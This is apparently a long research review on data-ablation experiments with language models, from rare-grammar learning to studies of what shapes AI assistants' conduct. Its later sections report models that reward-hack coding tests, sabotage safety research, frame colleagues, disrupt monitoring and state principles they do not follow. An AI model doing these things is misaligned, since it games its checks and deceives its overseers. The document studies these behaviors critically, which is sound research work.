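English speakers accept the phrase "a beautiful five days", although numbers normally come before adjectives ("five beautiful days") and "a" normally doesn't go with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model could learn this type of phrase from text that contained no examples of it.

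They used a collection of 100 million words from BabyLM, a challenge to train models on roughly as much language as a child hears. The experiment had four steps:

1. They wrote a search pattern for the phrase type and refined it against examples they had labelled by hand. It found 2,448 instances, in about 0.02% of the collection's 11.5 million utterances.
2. They deleted those instances and repeated other utterances from the collection, so that every model still trained on the same number of tokens.
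3. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch, for up to 20 passes through the text, with three seeds for each version of the data.
4. They tested the models on 2,027 examples of the phrase type that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not appear in the training text.

Each test phrase had four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. The score for a phrase $C$ was

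$$\text{SLOR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_u(C)}$$

where $p_m$ is the model's probability for the phrase, $p_u$ is the probability based only on how common each of its words is, and $|C|$ is its length. Dividing by $p_u$ keeps a phrase from scoring badly just because it contains rare words.

Models trained on the full collection passed 70% of the tests, and models that had never seen the phrase type passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. However, the correct phrase is in all four, so a model that scored the five versions at random would rank it first 20% of the time. The 47% result is well above both figures. Simple statistical models that predict each word from the previous one or three words passed none of the tests, so very local word patterns can't explain the models' success.

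Misra and Mahowald tested whether these models would accept any unusual arrangement of an article, an adjective and a number. They replaced every instance of the real phrase type in the training text with an order that English doesn't allow, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed 37% of the tests on the invented order, which they had seen more than 2,000 times, and about 43% of the tests on the real order, which they had never seen. Something in the rest of the text evidently helps models learn the real order more than the invented one.

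Each of these figures is an average over three seeds, so the drop from 70% to 47% is statistically significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 10 points. Misra and Mahowald also compare the 47% for the unseen real phrase with the 37% for the invented order, a difference that is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 4.4 points. It could be higher, since the 100 fine-tuned BERTs had a standard deviation of 17 points on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

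### Which related phrases mattered

Misra and Mahowald then looked for the indirect evidence. In each further experiment, they removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" along with one other pattern, and measured how far the average score of the correct test phrases fell.

| Also removed | Example | Instances | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word order after "the" and similar words | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
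| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| All measurements treated as singular, including the row above | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough phrases to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" | | 571,874 | Large |
| Utterances chosen at random | | 571,874 | Small |

In "a few days", "a" comes before a plural noun, and in "six months is a long time", a plural counts as a single amount. "A beautiful five days" combines both patterns, so a model that has learned these common patterns already has much of what it needs for the rare one. Removing the measurement phrases made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. The first row is surprising because "the beautiful five days" looks the most similar to the rare pattern.

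The result for adjectives and numbers may have a simpler explanation. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do in this collection, which alone could make "a beautiful five days" more likely than "a five beautiful days". The simple statistical models also responded strongly to this removal but hardly at all to the others.

These experiments measured the score of the correct phrase, not how often it scored higher than the faulty versions. The faulty versions may have become less likely too, so we can't infer from a large fall in score how many tests the models would now fail.

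Removing the related patterns mattered much less when the 2,448 direct examples stayed in the text. Misra and Mahowald also split those examples into halves, one with a wider range of words in the phrase than the other. Models trained on the more varied half usually gave higher scores to new phrases. Varying only the numbers made little difference, perhaps because one number is easy to swap for another.

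### What a filter misses and what else it removes

If the filter misses some examples, the model may have learned from those. Misra and Mahowald's search pattern found 17 of 18 in the final set of examples labelled by hand. They assumed that it had missed 300 in the whole collection. To test whether so few could matter, they rewrote 300 of the original phrases in an impossible order and trained models on the result. The models learned almost nothing about the impossible order, so they concluded that undetected examples don't explain their findings.

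This test is useful but has two weaknesses. A filter that catches 17 of 18 examples could be missing up to 27% of them, or about 900 here. Also, nothing else in English supports the impossible word order in the 300 examples. A model might learn more from 300 examples of the real order, because "a few days" and similar phrases also support it.

Removing text also changes the amount and mix of what remains. Repeating other sentences keeps the amount constant, but the model then sees less variety and trains on some sentences more often. Researchers therefore compare the targeted removal with a matched random removal, which deletes an equal amount of text unrelated to the hypothesis. If both do the same harm, the harm comes from losing text in general. In Misra and Mahowald's experiment, the random removal was as large as the largest targeted removal and did less harm than any of the three targeted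 removals that mattered.

Random removal can't control for subject matter, though. Deleting every sentence with a phrase like "a few days" or "six months is a long time" removes many sentences about time, money and distance, which are also the subjects of the test phrases. The models may have scored the test phrases lower partly because they had learned less about how people use words like "days". A stricter control would delete sentences that use the same nouns in other constructions.

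### Speech to children and by children

Language models need much more text than children do to learn a language, so researchers have asked whether children get better data. Feng, Goodman and Frank tested this in 2024 and found that speech addressed to children was not especially good training data for language models. Ordering conversations by the child's age made little difference, but the order of utterances within a conversation mattered.

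In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (October 2026), Feng and Frank removed young children's own speech from transcripts from cameras the children wore at home. For each of ten children, they trained small GPT-2 models on that child's transcripts without the child's speech, and others on the same child's transcripts with an equal amount of speech removed at random instead. They used three seeds per condition and compared the two conditions for the same child and seed.

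| Test | Child's speech removed | Random speech removed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting speech from all the homes (bits per word, lower is better) | 9.761 | 9.504 | 0.002 |
| Predicting speech from the child's own home (bits per word) | 8.845 | 8.562 | 0.002 |
| Zorro, a grammar test | 57.89% | 58.02% | 0.77 |
| BLiMP, another grammar test | 52.02% | 52.25% | 0.28 |

Removing the child's own speech from the training data made prediction worse for all ten children. The p-value of 0.002 is the lowest possible with ten children, because the test compares the result with all 1,024 ways of reversing the signs of the ten differences. Three seeds per child were enough because the effect went the same way every time. But the test text probably includes children's speech, which models trained without any would predict badly.

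Removing children's own speech had no detectable effect on grammar. This is weak evidence that such speech is useless for learning grammar, because the models had learned little grammar that they could lose. They scored only 58% and 52% on the two tests, where guessing gives 50%.

A larger experiment in the same paper also found clear effects on prediction and little on grammar. Feng and Frank trained 144 models on equal amounts of text from 16 children, with three samples of text per child and three seeds per sample. Every child's models predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95% of this advantage came from words that a model had not seen in its own training text, which can include names and household terms. On the Zorro grammar test, the variance between children was only 0.13 times the variance due to sampling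 and seeds. Someone who trained only one model per child could easily have attributed a high grammar score to the child's home when it was due to the sample or seed.

### Altering grammar instead of removing it

Some constructions, such as function words (small grammatical words like "the", "of" and "is"), are too common to delete without wrecking the text, so researchers alter them. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained GPT-2 models on ordinary Wikipedia text and on six altered versions, with three seeds for each. They altered the grammar test sentences in the same way and dropped any test item that an alteration had spoiled.

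Models trained on unaltered text scored 72.7% on average, and those trained without function words scored 60.7%. Shuffling which function word appeared in which position gave 67.0%, and moving function words away from the edges of phrases gave 69.7%. These three drops were statistically significant. Another version of the text had only five function words, with every article and similar word replaced by "the", for example. Models trained on it scored 70.9%, a drop of 1.8 points that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

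This matters for one of Yang and colleagues' main conclusions, that function words help most when there are few enough for each to appear often but enough to tell different structures apart. There is fairly good evidence that a language can have too many, since expanding the list tenfold lowered the score to 69.7%. The claim that it can have too few depends on the version with five, where the results from three seeds were inconclusive. Yang and colleagues also hid the function words from finished models to see how much the models relied on them, and report that these results were less stable across runs.

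Researchers can also build whole languages. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, studied phrases such as "John's destruction of the city", which express an event as a noun. They expressed the content of English sentences in 96 artificial languages, which combined different word orders and ways of marking who did what to whom. They trained three models per language, 288 in all, varying both the starting weights and the data order.

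The models reproduced some tendencies of human languages but also learned combinations of features that people rarely or never use. In one combination, verbs in subordinate clauses take a reduced form, and phrases like "John's destruction of the city" mark both participants the way ordinary noun phrases do. No language in the researchers' reference sample combines these features, but the models scored 89.7% on tests of such phrases. They scored 88.2% when subordinate verbs kept a full form, a combination found in 14 languages.

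Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld report averages over the seeds. They used only three seeds per language, but each of these two scores averages 36 runs across 12 languages. If the 12 languages respond alike, a gap of 1.5 points would be statistically significant as long as the standard deviation between runs was no more than about 3 points. Researchers who want a general answer can therefore spread their runs over many similar languages. But the content came from English, which may have favoured phrases that work as they do in English.

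In sign languages, researchers can remove a part of the body from the training data. American Sign Language (ASL) uses the hands, face and upper body. A yes-or-no question, for instance, may differ from a statement only in the signer's raised eyebrows. In *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested a model that translates ASL videos into English. For each video, the model had to give a correct translation a higher probability than one with a single error, such as "when" in place of "if".

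They first greyed out parts of the video while testing the finished model. But the model had never seen a signer without a face, so it might fail because the picture was unfamiliar, even if it had never used the face. They therefore retrained the model on videos without the face, and again on videos with only the hands. For most kinds of sentence, retraining gave similar results to greying out the video during testing. On numbers, for example, accuracy fell from 87% to 77% when they hid the face during testing and to 76% when they retrained without it.

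Two results are odd, though, because losing information shouldn't normally help. Retraining without the face raised accuracy on one set of "if" sentences from 70% to 89%, although raised eyebrows help to mark these sentences in ASL. On questions with words like "when" and "how", accuracy fell from 75% to 54% without the face but only to 63% without the face and body. Ordinary differences between training runs could produce both results, but Karabüklü and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used, and their significance tests account only for variation from the choice of test sentences. Repeating each condition with a few different seeds would show whether the pattern is real.

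### What a model's success says about children

Even with a perfect filter and many seeds, these experiments would only show what a certain kind of network can learn. Misra and Mahowald trained their models on up to 20 passes through 100 million words, or up to two billion words in total. Feng and Frank estimate that a young child hears 10 to 100 million words. The models also learned from text alone, without seeing what the words referred to or talking with anyone.

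A model and a child may also use different evidence even if both succeed. Children hear "a few days" too, but that doesn't show that they use it to learn "a beautiful five days". Feng and Frank compared their models with real children on one measure, the order in which they learn words. The models' order didn't improve predictions of when children learn words once the analysis included each word's frequency, concreteness and type. Feng and Frank say they don't consider GPT-2 a good model of how children learn language.

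Defenders of the method reply that some important claims are about what any learner needs, as in Chomsky's argument from questions that children rarely hear. If a network without inborn knowledge of grammar learns a construction from similar or poorer examples, such an argument fails for that construction, even if the network is very unlike a child. Misra and Mahowald argue this way when they call their result an "existence proof" for a learner with only weak built-in preferences.

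The reply succeeds against the general claim, but children might still be born with grammatical knowledge and use it, even if another learner could do without it. The reply also depends on the network having no equivalent advantage. Nobody builds English grammar into a transformer, but its design does favour some rules over others, as the experiments with brackets showed. The network also read its 100 million words 20 times, or two billion words in total, so its success doesn't refute a claim that children can't learn something from 100 million words.

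If a network fails without certain examples, that also doesn't show that a child would fail without them, or would need inborn grammar to succeed. McCoy and colleagues found that a network's failure can depend on its design and seed.

Misra and Kim (2024) defend a more modest use of language models in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*. They treat the models somewhat like laboratory animals, using them to get ideas for what to test in people without having to accept them as models of human thought. Their example is the choice between "gave a treat to Luna" and "gave Luna a treat". Some verbs allow only one of these patterns, and children have to work out which one.

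Misra and Kim train models on speech addressed to children and first check that the models handle basic grammar and reproduce earlier findings from experiments with children. They then give a model one sentence with an invented verb, such as "She pilked the ball to mommy", and measure how readily it accepts the verb in the other pattern, "She pilked mommy the ball". Only the first sentence changes between trials, so they can test far more combinations than they could with children.

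The simulations led to two predictions. One is that children's willingness to extend a new verb depends on whether the first sentence they hear it in orders the participants by prominence, which includes, for example, whether a participant is a pronoun. The other is that the participant named right after the verb matters most. Misra and Kim also designed laboratory experiments to test both predictions with children.

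## Changing the training that shapes an AI assistant's conduct

Similar experiments can show why an AI assistant behaves well or badly. Researchers change the text about AI in a model's training data, or how they train the model to be an assistant, and then measure how often the resulting model deceives people, seeks power or ignores its instructions. They call this behavior misaligned because it conflicts with what developers and users want. Only fairly large models can act as assistants, and these are expensive to train, so most teams have trained only one model per condition or repeated only a late stage of training.

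### Stories about good and bad AIs

Language models learn from much text about AI, including fiction in which machines lie to people or turn on them. A model might learn from this text how AIs are supposed to behave, and then behave that way when a developer turns it into an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of such text.

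They compared four versions, each trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One version had ordinary web text. Another had the same text without documents about AI. That filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which were replaced with repeats of other documents. The other two versions had ordinary text plus synthetic stories and articles about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose badly in one version's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

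The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions the stories were based on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

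The right-hand column is better evidence because Tice and colleagues generated no documents for its 1,503 questions. For each of the 2,671 questions in the left-hand column, they had generated thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, so the models had more or less read the answers. On the right-hand questions, stories of well-behaved AIs still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while stories of badly behaved AIs had no effect.

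Each version is a single training run, which took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The error bars reflect only variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions. Tice and colleagues say they couldn't afford more seeds, and cite the PolyPythias as evidence that training is stable from seed to seed. But measured gender bias was not stable in those models, although average accuracy was. Choosing between good and bad actions may be more like bias than accuracy.

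We can still calculate how small the variation between runs must be for each result to be statistically significant. The standard deviation must be below about 13 points for the drop from 45% to 9%, below 5 points for the drop to 31% after filtering, and below about 2 points for the rise to 51%. So there is fairly good evidence that stories of well-behaved AIs improve the choices, but very little that stories of badly behaved ones make them worse. Another weakness of the filtering result is that no version had an equal amount of unrelated text removed.

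All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time, and the model trained on stories of well-behaved AIs did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train away if a model has learned to recognise it, but the difference could also come from the seed.

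### Do the stories have to come early?

Tice and colleagues also branched runs off the ordinary model, adding stories about AIs either only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training, or only in an extra billion tokens afterwards. Before post-training, adding the stories late changed the models' choices more than spreading them throughout training. After post-training, the model given stories of well-behaved AIs throughout training made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them only in the extra stage. Adding the stories only at the end therefore produced most of the benefit with about a tenth as much added text.

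This doesn't show that early stories have little effect, because the model with stories throughout also had them in midtraining, and no model had them only at the start. The gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is also very weak evidence about which method is better, since it would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.7 points.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached the opposite conclusion about timing. They inserted short first-person comments judging the text against a set of written principles into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model with three billion parameters had the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens, while another had the same comments only in the final stage. After identical post-training, the first model followed the principles more closely, and its rate of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas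 was 19 percentage points lower. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

At a smaller scale of 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues take this to suggest that early training in values matters more as models grow, but they used only one seed. The 19-point gap is significant if the standard deviation between runs is below about 7 points. The growth from 4 to 19 points depends on four separate runs, so it is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 4 points.

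The two studies could both be right. The stories in the first describe what AIs do, while the comments in the second demonstrate a speaker's values. The second study's post-training data also continue in that speaker's voice, and when Minder and colleagues used ordinary post-training data instead, much of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. Perhaps late training on stories is enough to change which action a model expects from an AI, but not the model's general priorities. Testing this would require training the same models on each kind of text, with several seeds.

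For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added safety material, such as rewritten harmful documents and examples of refusals, from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Models that first received this material at 20% or 60% were usually the safest with ordinary text generation, but those that received it from the start were safest with a search method that discards continuations the model itself flags as harmful. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

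Sam and colleagues report a spread over five seeds, which almost certainly comes from generating text five times with one model rather than from training five models. Their results for the search method, which is deterministic, have no spread. If they had trained five models separately, the results would have differed under any method.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested Tice and colleagues' stories on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy of the pretrained model trained on stories of well-behaved AIs, one trained on stories of badly behaved AIs, and one skipped this step. All three then went through the same reasoning training.

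On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three behaved much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The differences mostly vanished on other tests. Seven tests used chats, including some based on real ChatGPT conversations. The model trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories scored about the same on five of these, and each did better on one of the other two. In tasks where the models acted with some independence, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning improved conduct on nearly all the chat tests, and it affected conduct more than the choice of stories did.

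The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | New runs for the main versions | One pretrained model for all versions |
| Added text | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | About 0.34 billion tokens, after pretraining |
| Post-training | Imitation and training on preferred answers, with safety examples | Imitation and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training |
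| Tests | Choices between two written actions | The same, plus chats and more independent tasks |
| Runs per condition | 1 | 1 |

Tice and colleagues' results support the claim that training on text about AI can change which action a model chooses in a written dilemma, and that light post-training doesn't erase the change. OpenAI's results suggest that adding a small amount of the same stories late in training has little effect on how a reasoning model behaves in more realistic situations. These claims are compatible, but we can't tell whether the effect was weaker in OpenAI's experiment because of the larger model, the smaller amount of text or the reasoning training. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so someone could test whether the effect survives reasoning training.

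Both models trained on stories did at least as well on the chat tests as the one trained without them, even when the stories were about bad AIs. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model. But the comparison model had no extra training. A copy trained on 340 million tokens about something else would show whether the subject matters. With one run per condition, even the lack of a difference is uncertain, because variation between runs can hide an effect as well as create one.

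### When later training points the other way

Part of the explanation may be that a small amount of later training can override midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

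Midtraining determined which rule the models learned. In new cases where the motives conflict, the largest model (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on text about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time after midtraining on text about profit. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. When asked in conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

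Midtraining was also a weak way to teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared only in midtraining. The largest model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues mostly ran one seed per condition. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, which is large and appears at several model sizes, but the smaller differences are less certain.

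Training for good conduct during reinforcement learning seems to generalize more widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the usual data at that stage with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. The resulting OpenAI model outscored a baseline trained with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 separate tests of conduct, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. In another run, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

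The wide range of tests makes it unlikely that the model just learned to do well on one of them. But the comparison is between one model and one baseline, and the tests are somewhat correlated. A lucky run could therefore raise many scores together, so the 44 wins aren't 44 independent pieces of evidence.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

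How far the misconduct spreads depends on the data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 sets of bad examples by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks, such as giving advice or summarising. A model fine-tuned on one set misbehaved more on the same task in another subject than on another task in the same subject. Good examples from almost any one combination of subject and task restored good conduct nearly everywhere.

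Askin and colleagues also varied pretraining, using a small GPT-2 model and an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers. They labelled one of the two as misaligned. Pretraining on a larger share of misaligned answers made the effect of later narrow fine-tuning spread further, at least for a hard task. The artificial language let them control what the model read more precisely than anyone can with a large model, but it also meant that "misaligned" answers were not actually harmful.

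Other studies suggest that the effect is uneven and easily disturbed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and found that their susceptibility varied widely, with no clear relation to size. Each of the 104 combinations was run with only one seed, so some of those differences may be chance. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misconduct almost immediately. When the researchers removed a superficial difference from the data but kept the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of bad and good conduct. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even examples of good conduct can produce misconduct, and averages most results over three fine-tuning seeds.

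Studies differ on whether training a model on good conduct beforehand protects it. Tice and colleagues found that training on their stories did not prevent emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model on bad medical answers and found that it kept more of its good conduct than the baseline did, but they say explaining why will take further work.

### Reward hacking and three attempts to reproduce a result

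Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that it can lead to emergent misalignment. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks used in the company's own reinforcement learning, and then, in unrelated tests, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests.

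Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because they had neither the model's weights nor the training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but their misconduct varied across models and tests.

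In one part of the study, the models were first given documents that described the cheating methods, and each then went through two reinforcement learning runs with different seeds. Neither of OpenAI's open models learned to cheat, but both Olmo models did. The table gives their overall misalignment scores, which average six tests, and the rates on the two tests where results changed most.

| Model and seed | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
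|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two seeds of each model have similar overall scores but differ on individual tests. In both models, one seed framed a colleague more often, while the other disrupted monitoring more often. A single test accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the first row, so a claim about "broad" misconduct in that run rests largely on that test. Golechha and colleagues also ran the same training with cheating made impossible, and the smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misconduct.

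Jose and Stastny (2026) ran more repetitions in *Shallow Beliefs*, training Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, on a simple set of coding tasks that reward cheating. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to. Training on a version of the tasks that blocked cheating reduced misconduct. This is the more important control, because runs that happen not to cheat may differ from the others in other ways too.

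They mainly wanted to know whether documents could stop cheating from leading to broader misconduct. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. If it no longer connected cheating with being bad, learning to cheat might no longer make it behave badly in general. But its misconduct after learning to cheat was worse with the documents than without them. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

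Jose and Stastny give a p-value of 0.008 for this difference. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five:

$$\binom{9}{4} = 126, \qquad \frac{1}{126} \approx 0.008$$

Every run with the documents scored higher than every run without them, so no other way of dividing the runs into groups of four and five gives a difference this large. The p-value is therefore the smallest that four runs against five can produce, and it would have been the same if the difference had been ten times as large. By the same method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.33 for two runs against two and 0.1 for three against three.

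This p-value is for the effect of the documents. It doesn't test whether cheating causes misconduct, because it compares cheating models with other cheating models. All four runs with documents also seem to have started from a single document-trained model, so they repeat the reinforcement learning but not the document training, which is the step Jose and Stastny were testing. Another round of document training might have turned out differently. The document-trained model was also somewhat more misaligned before it learned to cheat, mostly on one test, but leaving that test out raises the p-value only to 0.016.

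The documents could shape later conduct when they taught the model something new. In a second experiment, the documents described models that cheat as tending to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, the model reasoned that way more often, but only if it had been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association but may not be able to remove one established in pretraining. As in Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model's statements about its principles poorly predicted its behavior.

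Results also differ for one simple remedy, which is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed in this case. This prevented wider misconduct in experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Jose and Stastny, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit. The studies used different models, tasks and tests, so no one can yet say why their results differ.

### Looking for a better-behaved result from the same data

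A model trained on bad examples from one field, such as finance, could learn to give bad advice only in that field or to be bad in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a model towards the narrower lesson by changing how the learning rate rises and falls during fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several such schedules. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the advice at least as well as the other, judging by training loss, but behaved better elsewhere. With 24 questions, the largest gap in behavior was between 10 and 19 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the questions and the type of score. With the largest sets, of 200 and 320 questions, it was between 1.5 and 4 points.

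A search for the largest gap among many pairs will pick out differences due to chance, if there are any, as happened with Jordan's highest-scoring image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found no strong case of a run that behaved better. The runs that learned the bad advice most thoroughly generally behaved worst.

This was a mild intervention, however, and the schedules used only one model and one data set. All the runs started from the same weights and ended with similar training losses. A different pretrained model might learn the narrower lesson, as might the same model if its fine-tuning data also included good examples from other fields.

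### At which stage do values appear?

Other researchers test checkpoints from different stages of post-training to see when a model's values change. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models with three to eight billion parameters, and recorded whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the issue.

Most of the change came early in the part of post-training where a model imitates example answers. A three-billion-parameter Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to stay neutral on immigration within the first 9% of its fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, hardly became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Since both runs started from the same pretrained weights, the examples probably account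 for much of the difference.

The next stage, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, usually changed the model less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the better and worse answers in standard collections express nearly the same values. When they built pairs that differed in values, this stage did change the model. Even with standard data, though, one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

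*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed a single model, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, through all its published training stages and scored it on 265 values, such as age-appropriateness and luxury, using its answers to nearly 44,000 questions. The model became safer when it learned from example answers and less safe when it learned from preferred answers. Reinforcement learning changed little, probably because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. By contrast, Jagadeesh and colleagues saw broad changes when they rewarded good conduct at that stage.

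The training stage seems to matter less than the behavior its data reinforce. A single training history like Olmo's can't separate the two, because each stage used its own data and the order was fixed. It also can't show whether another run would follow the same path. Many of the 265 values rise and fall with how readily the model refuses requests, so there are far fewer separate changes than there appear to be.

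### Which part of training the experiments repeat

Only four of these studies pretrained models from scratch on different data. Three used ordinary language, and the fourth, by Askin and colleagues, trained a small model on an artificial language. The other dozen or so experiments started from existing pretrained models and changed only midtraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

| Study | What changed between conditions | New pretraining | Runs per condition |
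|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Texts about AI | Yes, for the main versions | 1 |
| Minder and colleagues | Comments expressing values | Yes | 1 |
| Sam and colleagues | When safety material starts | Yes | Apparently 1 |
| OpenAI | Stories in midtraining | No | 1 |
| Baines and colleagues | Midtraining and fine-tuning | No | Mostly 1 |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 5% of reinforcement learning data | No | Apparently 1 |
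| Golechha and colleagues | Whether training allows cheating | No | 2 for models trained on documents |
| Jose and Stastny | Documents, and whether training allows cheating | No | 4 or 5, of reinforcement learning only |

None of the three studies that pretrained on ordinary language repeated a condition with another seed, so we know almost nothing about how much an assistant's conduct depends on chance in pretraining. We know more about how much reinforcement learning varies from run to run. The effect of chance in pretraining could be large. Yang and Park found that fine-tuning results depended much more on the pretraining seed than on the fine-tuning seed, although their models learned geometry. The eight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* differed widely in how easily they became misaligned, but they also differed in their data and design, so we can't tell how much of the variation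 was due to chance.

A direct test would take several models that differ only in their pretraining seed and give each the same post-training and the same narrow fine-tuning. Madaan and colleagues' ten models, with seven billion parameters each, are about the right size for this. If all ten then misbehaved to the same degree, researchers could put more trust in experiments that start from one pretrained model. If only some misbehaved, researchers could learn little about the training recipe from a single model.

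If conduct varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, three runs per condition should be enough to confirm the largest pretraining effect, the drop from 45% to 9%, but detecting a rise like the one from 45% to 51% would take about 44. The claim that stories about bad AIs make models worse may therefore remain unsettled for a long time.

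## Identical copies given different experience, and the timing of experience

Most of the experiments on AI assistants' conduct used forked runs. The copies have identical weights at the fork, so they are more alike than any two animals can be. Researchers can therefore test whether one narrow feature of a model's experience matters, and whether the same experience has a different effect early in training than late.

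### An experiment with yoked twins

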